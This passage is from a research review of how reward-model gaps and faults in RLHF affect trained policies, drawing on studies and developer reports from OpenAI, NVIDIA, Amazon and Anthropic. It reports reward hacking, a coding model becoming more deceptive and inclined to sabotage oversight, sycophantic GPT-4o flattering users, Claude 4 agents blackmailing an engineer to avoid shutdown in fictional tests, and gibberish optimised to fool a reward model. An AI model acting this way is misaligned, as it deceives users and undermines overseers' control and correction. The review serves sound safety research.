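Some of the drop may come from the artificial rewriting. Speakers of the dialect rated text produced by some of the rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On the rewritten benchmark, all 17 models scored the standard English responses higher. On 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, 11 of the 17 scored the dialect slightly higher or showed almost no preference, though this test is weakened because Mire and colleagues had to score the texts without a prompt. The evidence for a small loss of accuracy is fairly good, but the evidence that reward models generally score the dialect lower is mixed.

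Accuracy can drop more when the language changes. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested existing reward models on RewardBench and on translations of it. One of them, ArmoRM, scored 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese. *mR3* (2025), which introduced reward models for many languages, also describes existing ones as weaker outside English.

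#### When English training is enough

Hong and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, which provides the best evidence that reward models can handle a category they were not trained on. They collected 86,000 English comparisons from five datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained one reward model on each language, then compared the English-trained model with each of the others on the other model's language. They did this with two 3-billion-parameter base models.

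The English-trained reward model had the higher average in all eight cases, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. Leaving a language out of the preference data therefore did little harm. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the base models having already learned many languages from their original training text. They also found that training on English comparisons changed the model's internal representations of the other languages least.

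The design favours English somewhat, because the other reward models learned from machine translations, which may have garbled some examples. The English-trained models had their largest advantage in reasoning, where they led by up to 27 points in Chinese. Many of those questions involve program code, which is easy to damage in translation. A comparison with preferences originally expressed in Chinese would be a harder test.

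The English-trained models had better averages, but on ordinary chat in Chinese they scored 54.7% and 58.7%, not far above chance, while the Chinese-trained models scored 68.7% and 69.8%. A developer who chose a model by its average would therefore get one that ranks everyday Chinese conversation poorly.

*Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) also found that reward models trained in one language gave higher scores to better responses in another. In all these cases of successful transfer, the base model had already learned the new category, and the standard of quality stayed the same. A good answer in English is usually still good in Spanish, but a good answer to a recipe question is a poor guide to answering a question about poison. Model size seems less essential, since Hong and colleagues' reward models were small, though larger size did help when Bai and colleagues mixed conflicting goals.

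#### Scores that shift with the language

Accuracy can stay high while the scores change. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four judges the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. Responses in languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81. English had the lowest average score.

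A shift in scores between languages matters most when a developer uses a fixed cut-off to filter responses. One reward model ranked 93% of English safety pairs correctly and 87% of Ukrainian ones, but 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed the same cut-off. In one example, a poor answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, although the model ranked it below the better answer in both languages.

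The effect on reinforcement learning is less clear. A bonus shared by every response to a Ukrainian prompt is a harmless constant error. The bonus would matter if a policy could get it by switching languages, for example by answering an English question in Hindi. Zhou and colleagues warn of this, but in their main tests the prompt and response were always in the same language. They don't show that a reward model would score a reply higher for being in the wrong language.

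### Disagreement on familiar text

An error rate in an uncovered category means little without the rate in covered ones. Revel and colleagues measured the rate for covered text on HH-RLHF, a dataset used to train the second OpenAssistant model. In 26% of pairs, that model still gave the higher score to the response people had rejected. In about 8% of pairs, it disagreed with people where the model trained without HH-RLHF had agreed with them.

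Many of these disagreements probably reflect doubtful labels. GPT-4 Turbo, which was not used to train either reward model, agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models did, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models could share a bias, but Revel and colleagues also traced some of the disagreement to ambiguous comparisons. Bai and colleagues had found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

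Some errors came from the reward model itself. When Revel and colleagues had texts rewritten in a more positive tone, its rankings often matched people's choices less closely. A study of a category missing from the training data should therefore use carefully checked labels and report how much agreement with them drops compared with a similar category that was included. A raw count of disagreements would combine the effect of missing training data with label noise and the model's bias toward cheerful prose.

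### Gibberish with high scores

A reward model can give unfamiliar text a low score. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 by giving it strings of 2,048 randomly chosen tokens as answers to 100 prompts. The strings scored −3.4 on average, while reference answers from GPT-5 scored 17.5.

They then searched for nonsense that the reward model would score highly. A language model wrote a response, a fixed rule replaced its tokens with others, and the reward model scored the resulting gibberish. They trained the language model with reinforcement learning to raise that score. With one replacement rule, the average score reached 33.6, and 97.6% of the responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. With another, the average was 43.8, and all 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's.

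The random strings show that this reward model scores most nonsense correctly. The search found the exceptions by optimizing for high scores, as RLHF does. Few benchmark questions would reveal such errors, because the responses in the benchmark come from ordinary language models.

The experiment is still far from normal RLHF. The replacement rule turned fluent text into gibberish before the reward model saw it, so the search started in a region that a normal policy would almost never reach. Zhang and colleagues also left out the KL penalty. A more realistic danger is that the reward model incorrectly scores a plain-English answer about dumping toxic waste, because a base policy might already write such an answer occasionally.

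### From benchmark accuracy to the trained policy

Malik and colleagues measured how well a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts its usefulness. They first tested best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks one of several responses written by a policy. A fixed policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and 113 reward models each picked one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Scores in the mathematics category predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

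The link was much weaker in PPO training. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Low-scoring reward models tended to produce weaker policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged around 60. A developer choosing between two reward models in that range would learn little from their benchmark scores.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse performance after RLHF. This is consistent with the correlations Shang and colleagues found, which stayed below 0.4.

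Best-of-N sampling only selects from responses the policy already writes, so the reward model's scores for very rare responses hardly matter. PPO changes what the policy writes and can make those responses common. The benchmark's responses come from about 20 other models, whose mistakes may differ from those of the policy in training. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the reward gaps, which matters for PPO but not for picking the top response.

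Malik and colleagues found that a good benchmark score was especially misleading in two cases. Results after PPO fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model was among the best on the benchmark. They also fell when the reward model was trained only on the Skywork collection but PPO used prompts from the Tulu collection.

The mismatch in prompts resembles the problem of missing categories, although the two collections share some kinds of request. It suggests that a reward model's usefulness depends on whether its training data match the prompts used in reinforcement learning. But Malik and colleagues compared these policies mainly with better-trained ones, and describe many of them as failing to improve, which doesn't mean they got worse.

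## What happens to a safe policy trained on a faulty reward

To show that a faulty reward made a policy worse, an experiment has to measure the policy both before and after training on that reward, and few do. Many report only how far a policy fell from its best point during training, or how it compares with a policy trained on a better reward, as Liu and colleagues did in their experiment with 19 harm categories.

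The cause of the fault also matters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without doing what people want, partly to optimisation that reaches outputs poorly represented in the evaluator's training data. In that broad sense, almost every over-optimised policy has a coverage problem. Missing categories are a narrower problem, and many of the best-known experiments have a different fault, such as wrong labels or a lenient judge.

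### Falling from a peak

Gao and colleagues published the classic over-optimisation curves in 2022. They measured a policy's distance from the base policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the base policy's gold reward to zero. During reinforcement learning, the gold reward roughly followed d(a − b log d), where a and b depend on the proxy reward model. This curve rises to a peak, then falls back to zero when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak (about 7.4 times the KL divergence). A policy can therefore be well past its peak and still have a higher gold reward than it did before training.

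In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with a language model as the judge. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical questions, each with a rubric of about 30 criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that GPT-4o mini, a cheap judge, marked as met. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 medical questions with criteria written by physicians.

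Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. The score of a policy trained on science questions fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%. By then its responses were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

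Both policies improved before they declined, so these falls don't show that either ended up worse than the original model. They also provide little evidence about missing categories, because each policy was trained and tested in the same field. The reward was faulty because the weaker judge was too lenient. At step 600, it wrongly accepted 41.5% of the medical criteria and wrongly rejected only 2.5%, according to the stronger judge. Many training criteria were generic, such as being well organised, and a policy can meet those with a template.

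### Qualities missing from the reward

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes closer to testing coverage and includes scores for the starting models. They trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a statement about a response is true. For harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus the probability that the response was harmful. For all other prompts, it was 1 minus the probability that the response was a refusal. The reward did not directly measure the quality of answers to ordinary questions.

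Training ran for 300 steps with β = 0.001 and used GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows the results for Llama, with two runs for each reward. The first two columns measure harmful compliance, so lower is better. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 805 general instructions.

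| Reward | HarmBench attack success | StrongREJECT score | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 0.018 | 50% |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 0.009, 0.013 | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Jev's probability plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 0.004, 0.006 | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict | 16.3%, 16.7% | 0.021, 0.022 | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| WildGuard's probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 0.046, 0.031 | 40.3%, 45.2% |

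With Jev's probability as the reward, Llama became safer, but its answers to ordinary prompts became much worse. Adding a helpfulness score for those prompts reversed the loss. For Qwen, the same addition raised the win rates from 16.8% and 19.7% to 44.1% and 46.5%. This is good evidence that leaving a quality out of the reward can damage a policy that already had it, although Lee and colleagues didn't compare the judge used for the win rates with human judgments.

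The exact solution suggests one way this could happen. If every non-refusal earned the same reward, training on ordinary prompts wouldn't change their relative odds. But with β = 0.001, a difference of 0.01 between two non-refusals in the estimated probability of refusal would eventually multiply their relative odds by exp(10), about 22,000. Tiny differences unrelated to quality could therefore steer the policy, even if training stopped long before that limit. Spillover from the harmful prompts could also have contributed.

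An earlier experiment in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) had a similar result. A policy trained only on AI feedback, with no reward for helpfulness, became steadily less helpful in crowdworkers' comparisons, though it remained reasonably competent for 250 steps. Another version, trained with helpfulness data but no explicit supervision of harmlessness, became both more helpful and more harmless. It ended nearly as harmless as a model trained for both, probably because the general principles behind the AI feedback also favoured harmless answers.

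Preference data can also cover the right prompts but lack the best responses to them. Crowdworkers labelling the harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues marked the more harmful reply, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to change the person's mind. The resulting policies over-optimised for harmlessness and became less helpful as a result.

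*Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that policies trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were significantly more harmless than policies trained on helpfulness data alone. This result compares trained policies with each other, so it doesn't show whether either kind became more harmful than its starting model.

In *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (2023), policies trained with two ready-made reward models failed to beat supervised baselines and did worse on two test sets unlike the training data. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) found that a 7-billion-parameter model improved on some types of task after PPO and got worse on others. Neither paper establishes that gaps in the reward model's data caused these results.

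### A blind spot in a safety judge

Before training, Lee and colleagues also checked whether their judge, Jev, missed harm. They gave it 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, and it confidently passed 30 of them (11.2%). It never confidently flagged a harmless response. A policy could exploit this by producing more of the harm that Jev passes.

To check whether this happened, a separate judge, Qwen3Guard, graded the responses without affecting the reward. The measure was the share of responses to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard rated unsafe but Jev confidently passed. Between the first 50 steps and steps 150 to 299, this share fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. The harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so the remaining harm, though smaller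 in total, was concentrated in the blind spot.

The yes/no reward had the opposite effect, raising missed harm by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. It gave 1 point if Jev's estimated probability of harm was below 50% and none otherwise. One likely reason for the rise is that a response with a 6% estimated probability of harm earned the same point as one with 0.1%, so the reward no longer favoured the safer response.

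The rise was significant only on medical prompts (5.2 points) and mental-health prompts (6.7 points), and attack success on HarmBench ended well below the starting model's 28.7%. This resembles the earlier calculation in which a policy became safer overall but more harmful in one category. However, the change on the health prompts was not significant under a second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Two people also checked responses from other runs that Qwen3Guard had flagged and Jev had confidently passed, and only 13.3% of those responses received a final label of harmful.

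Replacing Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, produced a different warning sign. Missed harm, as judged by gpt-oss-120b, rose in both runs, and significantly in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the missed harmful responses opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. StrongREJECT scores also ended higher than the starting model's. HarmBench showed a large improvement, so a developer who relied on it alone would have missed these problems.

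Some of the blind spot may be borderline responses that are hard to judge whatever the training data contain. WildGuard and another classifier, Llama Guard 3, each missed about half of the 30 responses that Jev missed, and the two human annotators often disagreed about such cases. Lee and colleagues don't trace the blind spot to a gap in any judge's training data.

### A bias tied to quality

A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson from correct labels. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the model's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the best and worst response to each prompt.

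Only the preferred response mentioned AI in 41.2% of these pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. The reward model scored the response with "AI" higher in 76.9% of new pairs with otherwise similar content. The share of responses containing the word rose from 19.4% before PPO to 100% after it.

The labels correctly identified the better answers, and no topic was missing, but the data lacked comparisons between a good answer without the word and a poor answer with it. Quality and the word almost always varied together, so in terms of Zhu and colleagues' theorem, the comparisons gave little evidence about their separate weights.

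Filling that gap wouldn't have solved the whole problem. Four outside reward models scored responses higher without the word "AI" when the content was similar. But using them to pick the best of several responses still made the word more common, because the policy's good answers tended to contain it.

These tests started with a policy built to have the flaw, so they don't show a sound policy going wrong. Hahm and colleagues also trained two models without the built-in link, using reward models that had learned from the biased data. At the checkpoint with the best win rate, the share of responses mentioning AI had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. A faulty reward can therefore give an ordinary policy an unwanted habit, though the effect was much smaller than in the policy built to have the flaw.

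### Spillover from wrong and right rewards

The strongest evidence of harmful spillover comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers in a single field (health, law, car maintenance or computer code). They tested it on 44 unrelated prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

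Such responses became more common during training and reached significant levels in many of the fields. The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy". Wang and colleagues suggest that training strengthened a general character the models had already learned from the text they were first trained on, because that character makes wrong answers more likely.

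The labels in this experiment were deliberately wrong, so it shows how far the effects of bad rewards can spread but doesn't measure how often missing categories produce bad rewards. The effect also depends on the proportion of bad examples. In a related experiment that used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o, broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but with code data, it took 75%. A reward model that fails only in a small category might not produce enough bad examples to cause broad misalignment.

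More natural faults had narrower effects. OpenAI's researchers trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on the same misalignment test, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

Correct rewards in one field seem to cause much less spillover. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, where a program checked the answers. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the average harmfulness score changed by −0.019 on a scale from 0 to 4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Supervised fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning raised the score by 0.83.

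Results varied by model. In one run, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rate of harmful responses on the largest prompt set fell from 62.6% to 38.0%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was the safest model at the start, but its rate on that set rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, which chance would not easily explain with 1,000 prompts. Its rate barely changed on the four smaller sets. For a policy that is already safe, the 32B model's result is more informative than the pooled average.

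Cho and colleagues also derive a limit on the change in safety for a given prompt:

change in the share of safe responses ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w], where w = exp(reward / β).

Here s is 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one, and the covariance and average are over the base policy's responses. In the toxic-waste example with β = 1, the limit is 27 percentage points, which equals the rise from 2% to 29% calculated earlier. If the reward is unrelated to safety, the limit is zero. But the proof treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't rule out spillover from one prompt to another.

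A policy can also become less safe while its ordinary behaviour still looks safe. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that models trained to use a search engine still refused most harmful requests, but made more harmful searches than their starting models when an attack prompted them to search first.

### How far a safe starting point protects

In OpenAI's experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the training with the same kind of faulty grader on a helpful-only version of o3-mini, trained without safety data. This version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Safety training therefore reduced the misalignment but did not prevent it.

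In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, safety training made no meaningful difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own responses. A safety-trained model rarely produces the worst responses, so the grader has few chances to reward them. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the supervised experiments used GPT-4o and the reinforcement learning experiments used o3-mini.

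*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A language model played the users and rewarded responses that would satisfy them. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they approved of advice that would harm them later, such as encouragement to start smoking. The fault was again in the labels, which came from short-sighted raters. The researchers measured how much more harmful the policy's responses to gameable users were than its responses to the others.

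When acting as a therapist, larger models became less harmful, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. The correlation was +0.81 in a general advice setting and +0.72 in a political opinions setting, where the harm was flattering the user's views. Describing the chatbot as a therapist in the prompts removed the positive correlation in the advice setting. Larger models seem to respond more to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at picking up subtle signs that a user wants approval.

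Those correlations are with model size, so they don't isolate the effect of safety training. To test that effect, Eshuijs and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models that had not been through chat or safety training. In the therapy setting, both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harm. This supports the idea that safety training protects a policy, though chat models also differ from these models in other ways. The researchers made this comparison only in the therapy setting, so it doesn't show that safety training increases harm in other settings, despite the paper's title.

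The runs were also short. Each produced 3,000 responses, about 1,500 of them to gameable users, so a policy that rarely gave harmful advice produced few harmful responses for the reward to reinforce. A longer run might have weakened the protection further.

Good behaviour at the start also didn't reliably predict how long it would last. In the therapy setting, the Qwen1.5 chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began with no measurable difference in how they treated the two kinds of user. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed that way for the first half of training, but then its harmfulness towards gameable users rose sharply, and it ended up worse than the two smallest models.

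## What developers have reported from production training

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the fault in the reward. Developers have also described faults they ran into while training models for release. Their accounts involve larger models and more realistic mixtures of rewards, but developers usually had to work out the cause afterwards.

### Limiting prompts to what the reward model can score

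The most direct report about coverage comes from NVIDIA. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, its researchers trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in a series of reinforcement learning stages, beginning with RLHF. The reward model had 72 billion parameters, and about 46,000 of its 82,000 training comparisons came from the HelpSteer datasets. To create other comparisons, the researchers had a strong language model answer a slightly altered prompt, so its answer was off topic for the original, and paired that answer with an on-topic one from a weaker model.

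When the RLHF stage included prompts unlike those in the reward model's data, training often became unstable or collapsed. The researchers blame inaccurate or misleading rewards, and they drew their final RLHF prompts only from the reward model's dataset. This is consistent with reward models erring in categories their data doesn't cover, but the researchers published no scores from the failed runs and don't say which kinds of prompt caused the trouble. A slow decline in one category might also be harder to notice than a collapse.

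NVIDIA also removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts, because later stages could check such answers with a program, which is more reliable than a reward model. In early experiments, leaving the mathematics prompts in had lowered scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, by 2%. A missing category doesn't clearly explain this drop, since the HelpSteer3 data include technical and coding questions and the reward model ranked 98.4% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs correctly.

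It is also unclear what the 2% is relative to. In the final recipe, RLHF without mathematics prompts raised AIME 2025 scores by 0.7 to 3.5 points. If the early run scored 2 points lower than a similar run without mathematics prompts, its policy could have ended slightly better or worse than it started.

The choice of prompts mattered more because NVIDIA's main recipe had no KL penalty to limit the damage from ranking errors. Training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model was still stable for hundreds of steps. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, it stayed stable for only 350 steps, even with a small KL penalty, and for 950 steps after the researchers averaged the loss differently and squeezed the rewards into a range from −1 to 1. A reward model's size can therefore affect how well it handles unfamiliar text, as Bai and colleagues found for conflicting goals.

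One gap in the reward model's training was useful because it encouraged the policy to give brief responses. The training data included no unfinished reasoning, so the reward model usually gave low scores to responses that ran out of space before the reasoning ended.

Amazon also restricted its RLHF prompts. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe for a 106-billion-parameter model that ends with RLHF. The team used a public 8-billion-parameter reward model and considered prompts from three public preference datasets. With HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team also left out prompts that required tool use or precise instruction following, because the reward model couldn't reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints.

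The reward model's scores on existing responses did not reveal the problem with HelpSteer3. On average, it scored the responses that people had chosen in that dataset 6.65 points higher than the ones they had rejected, compared with gaps of 4.98 and 4.18 points for the other two datasets. This suggests that the reward model could tell HelpSteer3's recorded responses apart and had more trouble with the policy's own, although an average gap does not measure accuracy.

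Chang and colleagues used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF after removing those whose recorded responses were empty or otherwise unusable. Training on the unfiltered prompts had noticeably weakened the model's coding and instruction following. HH-RLHF consists mainly of everyday conversations, so the loss of coding ability was probably a side effect of training on other kinds of prompts.

In the final run, the model's win rate against a reference model rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard general prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on three mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. The score on Seal-0, a set of difficult search questions, fell from 54.0% before RLHF to 51.4% in the finished model, a drop that could be due to chance.

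Neither company reports how accurately its reward model ranked the policy's responses to the prompts the company removed. The two reports show that developers find it worthwhile to restrict prompts, but we can't use them to separate the effect of missing training data from the effect of tasks that are hard to judge.

### Better answers that broke more instructions

NVIDIA measured its models before and after RLHF, and the table shows the percentage scores from *Nemotron-Cascade*. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The unified model can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first, while the other two always write it out.

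| Benchmark | 8B reasoning | 8B unified | 14B reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 71.7 → 89.9 | 70.0 → 90.1 | 73.9 → 93.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 → 67.3 | 56.7 → 67.2 | 63.1 → 72.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 71.6 → 75.1 | 72.8 → 75.0 | 81.1 → 81.8 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 66.3 → 45.5 | 70.8 → 50.1 | 68.6 → 56.2 |

Programming scores rose by about 10 points, although the RLHF prompts contained no programming problems. The researchers attribute the gain to shorter, less repetitive responses, so it was probably helpful spillover. But all three models became much worse at following checkable instructions, which they had done fairly well before.

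The researchers give two reasons for the decline. Some RLHF prompts resembled IFEval's, and the reward model favoured qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict constraints. For example, a fuller answer might score higher even if it exceeds the word limit. The researchers didn't test either explanation, for instance by removing the similar prompts and training again. They also don't say whether the reward model's data had few comparisons about strict constraints. The decline is therefore good evidence that a reward model's errors can damage a competent policy, but weak evidence that a gap in its training data caused those errors.

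The next training stage had the opposite problem. It rewarded responses when a program confirmed that they followed the instructions, and in early experiments, training on this reward alone lowered scores on open-ended requests. Unlike the earlier reward, it didn't measure writing quality, so a badly written summary could earn full marks as long as it was under 300 words.

The unified model's IFEval score recovered to 90.2% after all its training stages. NVIDIA could reverse the decline because RLHF came first and a later stage had a reliable reward for following instructions. Amazon put RLHF last to give the policy less time to exploit flaws in the reward model, but that leaves no later stage to correct any damage.

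### A habit that spread beyond the rewarded prompts

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to training for "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. The personality's instructions told the model to be playful with language, and a reward signal encouraged the style.

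Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's instructions alone could have explained some of this difference, so OpenAI examined the rewards, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score responses with these words higher, though this percentage doesn't measure how large the reward gaps were.

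The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so it did not explain why goblins appeared in other conversations. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without those instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions had risen from 1% to 5% of responses with the instructions, a rate of 0.02% without them would have risen to about 0.1%. The increase without the instructions was small in absolute terms, but it occurred among the 97.5% of responses that the reward was never meant to change.

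The habit also passed to a later model. Developers often use responses from one model to fine-tune the next, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also too common, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress the model's use of these words.

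This case is good evidence of spillover, the second of the two routes described earlier, and it was easy to discuss openly because it was harmless. It provides little evidence about whether reward models err in uncovered categories, because the reward erred on the prompts it was designed for. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the score came from a trained reward model or a language model with written instructions. Training again without the Nerdy reward would have tested the cause more directly, but the comparison of rewards and the tracking of mentions support the same explanation.

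### User approval as both reward and test

A more serious failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory, and incorporated fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

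An invented example shows how this could happen without any change in the main signal. Suppose it scores an honest response 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering response 2 points ahead. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest response leads by

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points.

If their share rises to 40%, the flattering response scores 0.2 points higher. With β = 0.1 and a base policy that flatters 10% of the time, the optimal policy then flatters 45% of the time, up from 0.2%.

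This failure came from bias in the labels, because users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. Missing categories are a poor explanation, since the ratings came from ChatGPT's users and probably covered a wide range of requests.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The other automated tests of behaviour looked good. The company also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but that trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

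OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment and doesn't report testing it by retraining the model without the new reward. Each update to GPT-4o also involved new post-training, so comparing an updated model with the previous version doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Chat training and agent tasks

Even when a reward model is accurate on every training prompt, the policy can fail in a setting that training left out. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap at Anthropic. In 2025 tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models acted as agents that could read emails and use other tools, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all of the models' harmlessness training was ordinary chat with no tools.

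Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: the safety training had rewarded the wrong behaviour, other parts of training had spread bad behaviour, or the safety training had left a gap. They think the gap was largely responsible. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from its original training text, including science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this idea.

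In a controlled comparison, they also took chat prompts from the harmlessness training and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Reinforcement learning with some of these altered prompts reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests slightly faster than training with the originals alone. The improvement was statistically significant, but they changed the tools and system prompts together, so it isn't clear which helped.

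The evidence that faulty rewards weren't the cause is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that behaviour in the agent tests kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model without their new methods. But that experiment used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it couldn't show whether rewards for coding or other skills had contributed to the original problem.

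Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios similar to the agent tests and fine-tuned Claude on about 10,000 responses that a language model judge had approved. This reduced the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses by the scores of the preference model, Anthropic's reward model for RLHF, worked less well, though they give no figure. They believe that the preference model was poorly calibrated about appropriate behaviour in this setting. They used its scores only to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning on those scores would have done.

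Chat training can carry over to agent tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned Claude on tool-free conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas, the misbehaviour rate fell to about zero. This result depended on the quality of the advice, since the rate was 19% when Claude didn't first revise its responses to fit Anthropic's written principles. The lack of tools in the original training data was therefore only part of the problem.

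Training on scenarios close to the test had narrower benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

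Agent tasks remain a problem across the industry. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four more kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Their causes may differ from the one Anthropic identified in Claude 4.

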